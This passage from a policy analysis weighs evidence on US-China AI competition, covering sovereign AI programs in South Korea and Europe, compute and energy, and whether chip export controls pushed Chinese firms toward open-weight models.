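The verdict that Chinese and American models are at parity is the most debatable. Rhodium Group itself reports that Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months while leading in downloads. Combining the two gives something like a tie, but the models aren't tied for a buyer who needs the best one or for a buyer who needs a free one.

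The energy score is also hard to apply abroad. Rhodium Group estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 if they used American hardware. With Huawei's less efficient chips, the same electricity would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American hardware. That electricity helps Alibaba run models in Inner Mongolia, but if the Kenyan government wanted its own data center, it would still have to find the electricity in Kenya.

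### Sovereign AI and what it imports

Many governments would like to depend on neither the United States nor China. In 2025, South Korea chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage to build national models under its sovereign AI program, Greverse reports. In January 2026, the government dropped Naver Cloud after finding that its model relied on a vision component from Qwen, a Chinese model. The program also depends on American hardware. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies. South Korea is still better placed than most countries, because those chips use Korean memory.

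The French company Mistral's early open models led the field after ChatGPT appeared. European models were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, but only 4% by February 2026. García-Herrero and Martens say Europe has no AI chip designer of global significance and no equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. The Europe 2031 forecast assumes that Europe will own only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031.

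Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of developing leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that would need $1 billion to match the leaders today would need $8 billion to $43 billion in three years. This is partly why they advise most governments to run models themselves instead of training their own.

That more modest kind of sovereignty still requires imported chips and often imported weights. But chips and weights a country already has are safer than a rented service, which could be cut off overnight. If Washington blocked chip sales to Switzerland, the chips in Swiss data centers would keep running for years, and downloaded models would keep working too, so the country would fall behind only gradually.

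Rhodium Group worries that small national projects will waste money by duplicating one another. In its pessimistic scenario for 2035, governments can't afford the independence they wanted and quietly accept Chinese money and components to complete their projects.

### Did export controls change these choices?

The export controls have probably helped keep other countries on American chips, because they have left Huawei with few to export. Rhodium Group adds that the US has made some trade deals conditional on following its export controls, which discourages governments from buying Huawei's chips. Nvidia would surely have led abroad without the controls, as it did before 2022, but it might have faced more competition in places like Malaysia.

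The effect on models is much less clear. Rhodium Group says the controls encouraged China to concentrate on cheap open-weight models. That is plausible, since publishing a model lets foreign users run it on their own chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of open models then leads to improvements, which attract more users.

But the timing doesn't fit very well. The main controls began in October 2022, while Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open ones between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. They seem to have been trying to repeat DeepSeek's success with R1. Graylin attributes open release to commercial competition. He says Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models.

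Companies with plenty of chips have also published models. Meta released its Llama models while it was buying hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. ByteDance faces the same controls as Alibaba but keeps Doubao closed. Chinese developers' sources of revenue are mixed evidence on whether chip shortages lead companies to publish models. Z.ai gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on customers' premises, which suits a company short of chips. MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to foreigners, so it needs chips to serve them, but it still publishes its models.

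The most systematic evidence is still Jin and colleagues' finding that Chinese programmers copied more language-model code around the dates of major American measures. But they inferred programmers' locations from the time of day, counting anything up to 17:00 as Chinese and anything later as American. If the times are in UTC, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" series includes the whole European working day and the American morning. Also, one of the four measures they studied, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy law.

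Chinese chatbots' share of web visits in other countries jumped in early 2025, and DeepSeek's release of R1, a good free chatbot, explains the jump far better than the AI Diffusion Rule does. The Biden administration published the rule in January 2025, within a week of R1's release, but few people choosing a chatbot had heard of it. It is also a coincidence that the share was lower again a few months after the Trump administration dropped the rule.

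Mozilla's report found that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026, the month Washington's order took Anthropic's newest models offline. Some customers may well have switched because of the order, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after it, and new models often bring a surge of testing. Developers published 180 to 210 new derivatives of Qwen a day through the first seven months of the year, with no obvious jump in June. OpenRouter could run a better test by checking its records to see whether customers who had been using Anthropic's models moved to Chinese ones on June 12, and how many moved back in July.
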